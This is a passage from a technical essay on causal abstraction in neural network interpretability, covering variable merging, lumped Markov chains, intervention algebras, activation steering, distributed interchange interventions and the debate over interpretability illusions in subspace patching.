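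Calories are a less clear-cut case. Xia and Bareinboim imagine a study that records the restaurant, the dish, its grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the diner's body mass index. A food scientist proposes replacing the three nutrients with calories, calculated as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat then have the same value, 36. This is legitimate if body mass depends on the nutrients only through that sum. If protein had some further effect, for instance by making people less hungry later, then five grams of protein and five grams of carbohydrate would have different effects, though both contain 20 calories. The formula for calories would still be correct, but calories would no longer be a variable in a causal graph of body mass. Likewise, a concept can be computed exactly from a network's activations without being one of the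 network's causal variables.

The invariance condition guarantees that a correct high-level equation exists, but a model fitted to observations can still miss it. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, patients take a drug in two doses. The high-level model omits the patients' wealth and records only whether a patient took both doses. Grouping one dose with none is harmless, because a single dose does nothing. But the drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. Among patients who choose to take both, 85.3% recover, whereas only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model can reproduce every observed frequency and still wrongly predict 85.3% for this intervention. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a fit to observations almost never carries over to interventions without further assumptions. Interpretability researchers can avoid this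 problem because they can put the network into any of the merged settings and compute the result.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations, applied in order, can produce any translation from cells to high-level variables. The analyst drops the variables that belong to no cell, merges each cell into one variable whose values are the cell's complete settings, and then merges some of those values. The operations follow directly from the translation, because its leftover variables, its cells and the functions that assign values to the cells already specify what each operation must do. The decomposition is useful because each operation can fail in a different way.

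Dropping an internal variable from a loop-free network is safe if no allowed intervention sets it. Its children inherit its parents, though, so the graph may end up with more arrows. Dropping an input is riskier because, if the input keeps changing, the variables it affects will vary together with no cause shown in the graph, as treatment and recovery did when the drug study left out wealth.

Merging variables loses no information about their values, because (5, 0) and (0, 5) are still different settings of the pair, but it may create a loop in the graph. If H₁ and Y from the capped-distance network are in one cell and K is in another, each cell affects the other, because H₁ feeds K and K feeds Y. Xia and Bareinboim exclude such cells by requiring that no causal path leave a cell and later return to it. This condition still allows some loops. If the only arrows are A → B and C → D, the cells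 {A, D} and {B, C} affect each other, although no path leaves either cell and returns. To rule out all loops, the cells need an overall order, which Xia and Bareinboim also mention and which their condition was evidently meant to ensure. Cells that each stay within one layer of a feedforward network always have such an order.

Merging values is the only operation that discards information about the variables the graph keeps. So once the analyst has substituted out the dropped variables and the arrows inside cells, the invariance condition can fail only at the merging step.

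### A network that computes the maximum

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Two of its hidden units are the same as H₁ and H₂ in the capped-distance network, and a third, S, adds the inputs.

- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- S = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- Z = ½(H₁ + H₂ + S)

H₁ + H₂ is the gap between the inputs, so Z is half the sum of the inputs plus half the gap between them, which equals the larger input. For inputs (1, 2), the hidden units take the values 0, 1 and 3, and Z is 2.

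The paper first drops S, so that Z = ½(H₁ + H₂ + x₁ + x₂). It then merges H₁ and H₂ into a pair and reduces the pair to a binary variable, B, which records whether x₁ is the larger input. The paper prints the condition for B = 1 as H₁ ≥ 0, but that always holds for a ReLU unit, so the condition must be H₁ > 0. In the resulting graph, the model compares the inputs and then selects one, so Z is x₁ if B is 1 and x₂ if B is 0.

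The compare-and-select graph finds the maximum the way most people would program it, and it gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network. But it is not exact if the experimenter may patch the pair (H₁, H₂). With (1, 2) as the base input and (5, 3) as the source, the patch sets the pair to (2, 0), so the network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 2.5. In the graph, the same patch sets B to 1, which selects the first base input, so the graph outputs 1.

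| Base | Source of the pair | Pair | Network | Compare and select | Half the sum plus half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | None | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (7, 8) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (5, 3) | (2, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | (3, 9) | (0, 6) | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| (9, 4) | (5, 3) | (2, 0) | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 |

The failures in the table are typical, because the compare-and-select graph gives the wrong output for every patch from another input that changes the pair. Let x₁ and x₂ be the base inputs, and let g be the first source input minus the second. After the patch, the network outputs ½(x₁ + x₂ + |g|). If g is positive, the graph outputs x₁, which equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)), so the two outputs match only if x₁ − x₂ = g. If g is zero or negative, the graph outputs x₂, and the same calculation gives the same condition. When that condition holds, the pair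 already has the values that the patch gives it.

B violates the invariance condition because B = 1 merges (H₁, H₂) = (2, 0) with (8, 0), which give different outputs, 2.5 and 5.5, when the inputs are held at (1, 2). If we instead merge settings with the same sum H₁ + H₂, the high-level variable is the gap E = |x₁ − x₂|, and Z = ½(x₁ + x₂ + E). This graph is exact for every setting of H₁ and H₂, because they affect Z only through their sum.

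The two graphs describe different algorithms. In the exact one, the network adds half the gap between the two numbers to their midpoint, without determining which number is larger. H₁ is positive exactly when x₁ is larger, so a classifier trained on the hidden units could recover that information perfectly, but the network doesn't use it to compute the output.

### The coarsest merge that works

For any choice of cells in a loop-free network, there is a simplest consistent way to merge their settings, and an analyst can find it by working backwards from the output.

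The analyst first substitutes out the dropped variables, orders the cells so that each feeds only later ones, and decides which outputs, if any, to treat as the same. The analyst then works through the remaining cells from last to first, merging two settings s and s′ of a cell if, whatever values the other cells take, every cell that this cell feeds directly falls in the same class under s as under s′. The rule is never circular, because the later cells already have their classes. The classes of each cell's settings don't overlap, because if s has the same effects as s′, and s′ the same as s″, then s has the same effects as s″.

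The resulting merge satisfies the invariance condition. If two states of the network translate to the same high-level state but differ in several cells, we can turn the first state into the second by changing one cell at a time. Each change replaces a cell's setting with another from the same class. By the rule, this leaves the class of every later cell unchanged, whatever the settings in the rest of the network. So the two states have the same high-level effects.

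No consistent merge with the same output classes is coarser than the one our backward rule gives. If another such merge puts s and s′ together, the invariance condition requires every cell they feed to land in a single class of that merge. Near the output, these classes are the output classes, so s and s′ have the same effects under our rule, which therefore merges them too. Repeating the argument cell by cell back to the inputs shows that the backward rule merges everything that any such merge does. The proof needs finitely many cells, but a cell may have infinitely many settings, as in the networks above.

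For the capped-distance network, the rule merges all settings of (H₁, H₂) whose sum is at least 2, because they all give Y = 2. So D is consistent but finer than necessary, and the coarsest variable is C = min(D, 2). If each input has its own cell, the rule merges no values of x₁, because for any two different values, setting x₂ equal to one of them makes the output 0 in one case and more than 0 in the other. If both inputs share a cell, (6, 1) merges with (9, 1) and with every other pair at least 2 apart. The input, the middle of the network and the output then all have the same range of values, and the graph only copies a number along a chain.

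Splitting only some of the coarsest classes can make the graph inconsistent. Suppose the analyst keeps the merged input pairs from the last graph but puts D back in the middle. The pairs (6, 1) and (9, 1) count as the same input, but the first gives D = 5 and the second gives D = 8, so the input cell needs finer classes too. An analyst who wants more detail in one part of a graph may have to add it everywhere upstream.

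Coarser outputs often help less than expected. Suppose an analyst of the maximum network wants to predict only whether Z exceeds 5. Any two different gaps E below 10 have different effects, because for some sum of the inputs, Z exceeds 5 with one gap but not with the other. Only gaps of 10 or more can be merged, because with positive inputs they always make Z exceed 5.

The right merge also depends on which effect the graph describes. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study a quantity X that influences another quantity, Y, over time. Suppose each new value of Y is the previous value of X, plus half the previous value of Y, plus noise. Y then depends on a weighted sum of past values of X: X one step earlier, plus half of X two steps earlier, plus a quarter of X three steps earlier, and so on. Holding X at 3 throughout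 makes this sum 6, as does setting X to 6 one step earlier and to 0 at all other times. Both interventions have the same effect on Y at that moment, so "set the weighted sum to 6" is well defined. But the average of Y over two successive steps weights the same values of X differently, so it requires a different merge.

A cell may have no settings that can be merged. If a network outputs the last digit of a + b, where a and b are digits, any two different values of a give different outputs whatever b is. Each variable in the coarsest graph then has as many values as its cell has settings. For example, a cell of ten units with 1,000 possible values each gives a variable with 10³⁰ values.

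Every network admits some high-level graph, because an analyst can always satisfy the invariance condition trivially by not merging any settings of the activations. But a network may not admit a graph small enough to be useful, or the particular graph a researcher has proposed.

### Lumped Markov chains and causal partitions

Probability theorists studied the same problem earlier for Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell asked when one can lump states into classes and still have a Markov chain. Their theorem, which Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) restate in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, requires all states in a class to have the same total probability of moving into each class. These shared probabilities become the transition probabilities of the lumped chain.

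Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. Rain and snow each continue with probability ½, turn into the other with probability ¼, and turn into nice weather with probability ¼. We can lump rain and snow as "bad weather" because bad weather follows either of them with probability ¾. Lumping nice days with rainy ones would not work, because snow follows a nice day with probability ½ and a rainy day with probability ¼.

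*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that when lumping fails, the lumped process is not a Markov chain for at least some starting distributions. Its future then depends on its history as well as its current class, because the history affects how likely each state within the class is. In Oz, if one nice-or-rainy day follows snow, the chance of snow the next day is 37.5%. If two follow snow, the chance is 30%, because the second was probably rainy.

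The classes in a Markov chain must be the same at every step, so splitting one class may force a split in another. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) starts with all states in one class and splits classes until no more splits are needed. The paper proves that this gives the coarsest partition for "exact" lumpability, a variant that compares the probabilities of entering each state instead of leaving it. A feedforward network needs only one pass from the output to the inputs, because each cell has its own classes.

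Exact lumping is rare for any grouping fixed in advance. According to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022), the chains that permit it form a null set, so choosing transition probabilities at random has no chance of producing one. A grouping fitted to the network can still be exact, as the weighted sum was where the plain average failed, so the result does not imply that trained networks almost never have exact high-level variables. If a cell of 100 units affects the rest of the network only through ten weighted sums, those ten numbers always suffice. Groupings that a researcher chooses before examining the network, with round coefficients or sharp categories, are the most likely to fail.

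Training may also produce regularities that random numbers lack. Atay and colleagues show that a chain is lumpable if it has a symmetry that lets one swap the states within each class without changing the transition probabilities. The maximum network has this kind of symmetry because swapping the values of H₁ and H₂ never changes the output.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses the same idea to define which features of an image cause a behavior. Two images belong to the same causal class if showing either one, with everything else unchanged, makes the behavior equally likely. In the paper's example, a hidden factor puts vertical bars into images and independently makes the behavior more likely, while horizontal bars cause the behavior directly. Both kinds of bar predict the behavior, but adding a vertical bar to an image doesn't change the behavior's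 probability, so only horizontal bars distinguish the causal classes.

There is a proof that images with the same predictive value almost always have the same causal effect. An experimenter can therefore sort images by what they predict and test just one from each group. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends this result to continuous quantities by sorting their values into bins.

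In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) also let the effect have many parts. They simulated 100 neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. From 10,000 images and the neurons' responses, their algorithm recovered the four causal classes of image: no bar, a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, and both.

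If only the pulse matters, these four classes reduce to two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. "Contains a vertical bar" has the same problem as total cholesterol. It is not a well-defined cause of the pulse, because some images with a vertical bar produce a pulse with probability 0.8 and others never do, depending on whether they also contain a horizontal bar.

Chalupka and colleagues accept that the coarsest classes may be little or no coarser than the raw measurements. They also show that almost no systems permit further simplifications like the one for the pulse, where the analyst ignores part of the effect and merges the causes accordingly. When such a simplification exists, they take it as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms. By the same reasoning, we would learn something about how a trained network is organized if we found that it had a small exact graph,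 because most systems have none.

Their method for merging effects cannot group the possible outputs of a deterministic network. It merges two effects only if they are equally probable after every intervention. But each intervention on a deterministic network produces one output with certainty, so an output that can occur is never merged with another. The analyst has to choose the output classes, as in the backward construction.

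### Averaging over the differences

A researcher may want to keep a merge that fails the invariance condition, perhaps because the exact graph is too large to read. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, propose projected abstractions, which treat the information lost in the merge as random. Intervening on the high-level variable then means choosing at random among the low-level settings that share its value.

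In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, two insurance companies each sell three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and an analyst wants to record only whether a plan is cheap. The effect of "buy a cheap plan" is ambiguous because the two cheap plans have different success rates, so the projected abstraction weights them by how often each company sells them. At the first company, 80% of the cheap plans sold are plan 1, so a claim under a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company the proportions are reversed, and the probability is 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, when interventions are interpreted this way, a projected abstraction gives correct answers to all questions about its high-level variables, including questions about what would have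 happened.

However, the merge complicates the graph. In the original model, the company affects claims only through the plan. After the merge, claims under a cheap plan from the first company succeed more often than claims under one from the second, so the graph needs a new arrow from company to claim. In general, when a merge violates the invariance condition, the parents of the merged variable gain arrows to its children. If the variable has several children, they may also need a hidden common cause, because they all respond to the detail that the merge discarded. A badly lumped Markov chain depends on its history for the same reason. The new arrows can make the graph less informative, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect.

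The predictions also depend on more than the mechanism. If the first company began to sell plans 1 and 2 equally often, the success rate for its cheap plans would fall from 0.74 to 0.5, even though neither plan had changed. The average across companies also depends on their market shares. The paper reports an average of 0.596, which assumes shares of 70% and 30%, but the model specifies equal shares, which give an average of 0.5.

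In a deterministic network, a projected abstraction may also leave some interventions undefined. Its weights are the probabilities of the low-level settings given the merged variable's parents. In the maximum network, the inputs (1, 2) fix the pair (H₁, H₂) at (0, 1). Every setting with B = 1 then has probability zero, so there are no settings to average over when B is set to 1. Xia and Bareinboim allow other choices of weights, and an experimenter could draw the pair from random source inputs whose first number is larger. If the sources are (5, 3) and (9, 1), the network outputs 2.5 and 5.5, which average 4. If they are (5, 3) and (4, 3), the outputs are 2.5 and 2, which average 2.25. The effect of B on the output would then depend on which source inputs the experimenter happened to include in the test set.

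## Which edits to activations combine like settings of variables

Most of the edits so far have replaced the values of whole units. Interpretability researchers also add vectors to a layer's activations, or overwrite only the activations' component along one direction. A high-level graph covers such an edit only if it counts as setting one of the graph's variables. Whether it does depends on how edits combine, because an experimenter can make several in a row.

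### The two laws of setting variables

Settings of variables obey two laws, which Geiger and colleagues use to describe how edits should combine:

- Edits to different variables commute. Setting H₁ to 5 and then K to 3 gives the same result as setting K first.
- A second edit to the same variable erases the first. Setting H₁ to 5 and then to 2 gives the same result as setting it to 2.

A set of edits is an intervention algebra if its members combine exactly as the settings of some list of variables do. Theorem 20 shows how to build one from any collection of basic edits sorted into classes. Two sequences of edits count as the same whenever the two laws make them the same: a later edit erases an earlier one from the same class, and edits from different classes can be applied in either order. The result is an intervention algebra with one variable for each class and one value for each edit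 in the class. This works because the laws reduce any sequence to at most one edit per class, sorted by class, which amounts to a list of variables with their values.

Theorem 21 extends this to edits that replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant. These edits and their combinations also form an intervention algebra, because replacing the same equation a second time erases the first replacement.

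The recipe assumes that two sequences of edits have the same effect only when the two laws require it, but actual edits may not satisfy this assumption. Suppose a layer has three units, and three edits each set a different pair of units to zero. The edits commute, and repeating one changes nothing, so they obey both laws if each has its own class. But any two of them together set all three units to zero, so the third edit has no further effect. If each edit set a separate variable, the third could still change something after the other two.

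Edits to a single variable can form an intervention algebra, combining like settings of many separate variables. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a variable holds a whole number and each edit fixes one of its digits, so each digit acts as a variable. Starting from 352, setting the tens digit to 4 and the units digit to 7 gives 347 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 4 and then to 9 gives 392, the same result as setting it to 9 alone.

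Negation breaks the second law. If a variable is 0 or 1 and the edit replaces its computed value x with 1 − x, then applying the edit twice restores x.

### Adding a vector is not setting a variable

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations, usually to push a language model towards some behavior. If the activations are (1, 1) and the vector is (2, 0), adding it once gives (3, 1) and adding it twice gives (5, 1). The second edit adds to the first instead of erasing it, so steering satisfies the first law but not the second.

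Every edit in an intervention algebra, including a combination of several, fixes certain variables at certain values, so repeating it changes nothing. Adding a nonzero vector to the activations is not such an edit under any change of variables, because adding it a second time changes the activations again.

A high-level model can still describe steering as modifying the equation for a variable instead of setting its value. If a network stores a count along some direction, adding a vector in that direction might correspond to "increase the count by 1". *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) notes that edits which modify equations need not form an intervention algebra, and requires only that the intervention map preserve an order on them. Geiger and colleagues also let the analyst define the intervention map on steering edits. They warn that an analysis without interchange interventions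 will not show how a network reasons, though it may show how to control it, because steering can change activations that are the same for every input.

### Directions that interfere

To set a value along a direction, the experimenter has to overwrite what is there. If v is a vector of length 1 and h is the layer's activation vector, this edit sets the component of h along v to c:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v.

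Repeating the edit with a new value of c replaces the old one, so the second law holds. The first law can fail when two directions are not perpendicular. For example, setting the component of (1, 1) along (1, 0) to zero, and then the component along (1, 1)/√2, gives (−1/2, 1/2), but the reverse order gives (0, 0).

| First edit | After the first edit | After both edits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero along (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1/2, 1/2) |
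| Zero along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first row, the first edit sets the component along (1, 0) to 0, and the second edit then changes it to −1/2.

The edits commute if the experimenter uses the two directions as coordinate axes. Every point in the plane equals a(1, 0) + b(1, 1) for exactly one pair of numbers a and b. For example, the point (1, 1) has a = 0 and b = 1. Setting a to 0 leaves it in place, and setting b to 0 moves it to (0, 0), so both orders end at (0, 0). Whatever values the experimenter chooses for a and b, the edits end at the point with those coordinates in either order.

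This works because the new edits measure along one direction and move the point along another. Sutter and colleagues derive the general form for an interchange intervention on a single coordinate:

h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))w.

Here the edit reads the difference between source and base along the direction r and writes along the direction w. For a, r is (1, −1) and w is (1, 0), while for b, r is (0, 1) and w is (1, 1). Each edit's r and w coincide when the change of coordinates is a rotation. Two edits of this form commute for all values exactly when each edit's r is perpendicular to the other's w, as is true of a and b.

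The right way to edit a feature therefore depends on which other features the analyst recognizes. At (1, 1), perpendicular projection onto (1, 0) gives 1, but a is 0 because the direction (1, 1) accounts for the whole activation.

In a layer with more features than dimensions, not every feature can have a reading direction that gives 1 on its own writing direction and 0 on all the others. If every feature had one, no writing direction could be a linear combination of the others, because its reading direction would give 0 on that combination instead of 1. A layer with n dimensions can have at most n such writing directions. This limit applies to features with fixed directions. A more complicated code can avoid it, for example by storing several features as different digits of a single number.

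Sparse autoencoders usually exceed this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which often has many more features than the layer has dimensions. If a dictionary for the plane contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then turning on the first two features produces the same activation as turning on only the third. The rest of the network receives the same vector in both cases, so it cannot respond differently.

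Geiger and colleagues treat a sparse autoencoder with perfect reconstruction as a one-to-one translation between activations and features, and add that real autoencoders never reconstruct perfectly. If the dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions, even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that the features can be set independently. The translation would be one-to-one only for the lists of feature values that the autoencoder produces, and changing one value may give a list it never produces.

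Edits to crowded features may still interfere only slightly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) models a layer as a sum of feature directions and reads each feature by projecting the layer onto that feature's direction. If the directions have length 1, increasing one feature by 5 changes the reading of another by 5 times the cosine of the angle between them, or 0.5 if the cosine is 0.1. An edit distorts the output only slightly if the directions are almost perpendicular. How much the result of overwriting two features depends on their order also depends on this cosine, so nearly perpendicular features nearly obey the first law.

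### Distributed interchange interventions

A variable can be spread over several units even when there is room for all of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

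- H₁ = cos(20°)x₁ − sin(20°)x₂
- H₂ = sin(20°)x₁ + cos(20°)x₂
- O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if O is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious high-level model copies each input into its own variable and then combines the two copies. To test whether H₁ is the copy of x₁, we can take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting the first copy to its source value should change the answer to "true".

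| Edit to the base (0, 1) | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Patch H₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Patch the first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Patching H₁ fails because each unit depends on both inputs. The last row shows a distributed interchange intervention. The experimenter rotates the hidden activations of both runs back by 20 degrees, which recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). The experimenter then copies the first coordinate from the source to the base and rotates the result forward again. This changes both units but only one variable.

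Theorem 30 of Geiger and colleagues' later paper covers this procedure for any one-to-one translation of the network's state, not only rotations. The analyst rewrites the network's equations in terms of the new variables. Setting a new variable then corresponds to a definite edit of the old ones. The analyst computes the activations, translates them, overwrites the new variable, and translates back. By the theorem, the rewritten model is an exact transformation of the network for these edits. The edits form an intervention algebra because they combine as the settings of the new variables do.

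The fact that variables obey the two laws is therefore not evidence that a network uses them. Every one-to-one translation of the activations produces variables that obey the laws, even if it scrambles the activations beyond recognition. The laws rule out edits that cannot be settings of variables, such as steering, but they don't show which of the remaining edits reveal how the network works.

### The dispute over subspace patching

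In 2023, researchers began to argue about what a successful patch along a direction shows. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a network that copies its input x through three hidden units. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and the third passes x to the output.

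Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs' first-unit activations and adds half of it to the second unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch activates a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run.

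They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name as the giver of an object and stops before naming the recipient. If John is the giver, the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, which later heads use. The MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary neurons, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent, to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running sum of every component's output.

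| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The middle column measures preference by log-odds, so 100% means that the model no longer favors either name on average. In the MLP, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the full activation. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. This fits the toy example. The MLP's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero, so many such directions exist.

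Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", showing that the same test would also classify a correct direction as an illusion. They applied the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but the output was only 1.8 after they removed the part of the unit's direction that the output weights ignore.

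Wu and colleagues leave the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, patching along what remains of the third unit's direction gives 5, the full effect, so the test no longer rejects that direction. But the test then also accepts the supposedly illusory direction, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one keeps 20%. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot pick out the correct direction in this network, though their worked number depends on omitting the original method's rescaling. The test can use more information in GPT-2, where the MLP has hundreds of output dimensions instead of one.

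In their reply, Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring success by how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removes. Suppose the model is choosing between two names, and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025. The patch removes about half of the preference but changes no answers. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP patch, which changed 4.2% of answers, as a failure to find anything there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer, because three components with similar effects could change it together.

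The two groups largely agree about the measurements and disagree mainly about how to interpret them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the learned direction gave the expected answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles of the directions in the toy network are a matter of convention, because rotating its hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the faithful one. They argue that this reasoning does not apply to GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

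Both the correct patch and the misleading one put the toy network in a state that no input produces, so that alone can't make a patch misleading. The correct patch, to the third unit, produces (1, 0, 5), where the mismatch is in the first unit, which nothing downstream uses. The misleading patch activates a unit that is otherwise inactive.

### How far edits push activations from their natural range

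The natural range of a network's activations is the set of activation vectors that inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual units stays within this range for every choice of base, source and units only if the range contains every combination of the values that the separate units take. If a combination is missing, an experimenter can build it by patching one unit at a time from natural vectors. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disk of radius 1, patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the units' axes avoid this problem.

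A graph can still match the network when a patch creates a combination of activations that no input produces. In the capped-distance network, inputs never make H₁ and H₂ both positive. If a patch sets both to 5, the network computes K = 8 and Y = 2, and the graph with D = 10 also gives Y = 2. Grant and colleagues consider such combinations harmless for many claims if the later computation is insensitive to them, but not for claims about the internal steps of that computation.

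Their example of a harmful departure has two classes of input, A and B, each with two possible activation vectors. Three ReLU units take these vectors as input, and the network outputs A if the sum of the units' values is positive.

| Input | Activations | Units' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
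| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 |
| B, case 1, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 |

The steering vector is the average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors. Adding it changes the answer to A, but only through the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. When Grant and colleagues move the edited vector to the nearest mixture of the A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the network no longer classifies it as A. They take this as confirmation that the edit worked by leaving the natural range, but no input produces this mixture either, so averaging natural vectors doesn't guarantee a natural one.

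A hidden pathway can also lie dormant. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third possible answer, C, to the network. The edited network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher, but the unedited network answers C only above 1.25. If an experimenter tested only values below 0.75, the edit would appear to work perfectly.

Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models to find out how common such departures are: adding mean differences, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. The first two experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third used a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. In all three, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other. They caution that this doesn't invalidate conclusions drawn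 with these methods.

They then added a penalty to alignment search that pulls each edited vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended high-level values. In the language model, a small penalty brought edited vectors closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. They also trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes. Training the alignment for this network on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The distance measured in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on classes left out of training. Smaller distances made alignments more reliable in this simple setting, but the penalty doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

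Steering vectors can be very large compared with natural changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with patching all the remaining layers from a run that gave the target answer. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and they achieved 54% and 82% of the full patch's effect. Steering by a natural amount had little effect, and replacing the activation at a single layer achieved less than 2% of the full patch's effect. The large vectors controlled the answer without recreating the state that the models normally use at that layer. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an edit that makes a model refuse shows that editing there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the model normally refuses by that mechanism.

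Steering can instead follow the shape of the natural activations. If they lie on the unit circle, the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) cuts inside the circle through (0.5, 0.5), while the arc passes through (0.71, 0.71). *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) chooses a position on a fitted curve or surface and replaces the activation with the point at that position. Unlike adding a vector, this obeys the second law, because a new position replaces the old one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two kinds of path for activations that represent distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a fixed spread of 100. Steering in a straight line gave predictions far from any distribution with that spread, while following the curve kept them much closer.

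### What restricting edits to natural values costs

Geiger and colleagues assign a high-level value only to cell settings that some input produces, so a graph cannot fail or succeed because of a setting that the cell never takes. This still allows combinations of settings that no input produces. If H₁ and H₂ have separate cells, for example, an experimenter may set both to 5.

If those combinations were banned, "set H₁ to 5" and "set H₂ to 5" would each be allowed, but doing one after the other would not, so the edits would no longer combine like settings of two variables. Putting both units in one cell solves this problem because the natural pairs become the values of a single variable. But the graph can then no longer describe what each unit does separately.

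Requiring the state of the whole network to be natural would be too strict, because the only edits left would be changes of input, and these cannot distinguish D from W, the variable that recorded which input was larger. Interchange interventions can distinguish them only because they create states that no single input produces.

The natural range also depends on which inputs the analyst considers. If the two inputs of the capped-distance network never differ by more than 2, K is always 0, and a patch that activates it seems to use an inactive pathway artificially. But if the analyst includes inputs such as (6, 1), the network normally uses that pathway to cap the distance.

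## Why dependence need not pass along a chain

Patching components one at a time reveals single links, which don't always combine into a chain. Changing a unit A can change a later unit B, and changing B can change the output C, even when changing A leaves C the same. This happens in the capped-distance network discussed earlier. Patching K between the inputs (5, 2) and (6, 1) shows that H₁ affects K and that K affects Y, but patching H₁ from (5, 2) into (6, 1) leaves Y at 2.

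| Patch | H₁ | K | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| H₁ from the source | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| K from the source | 5 | 1 | 4 |

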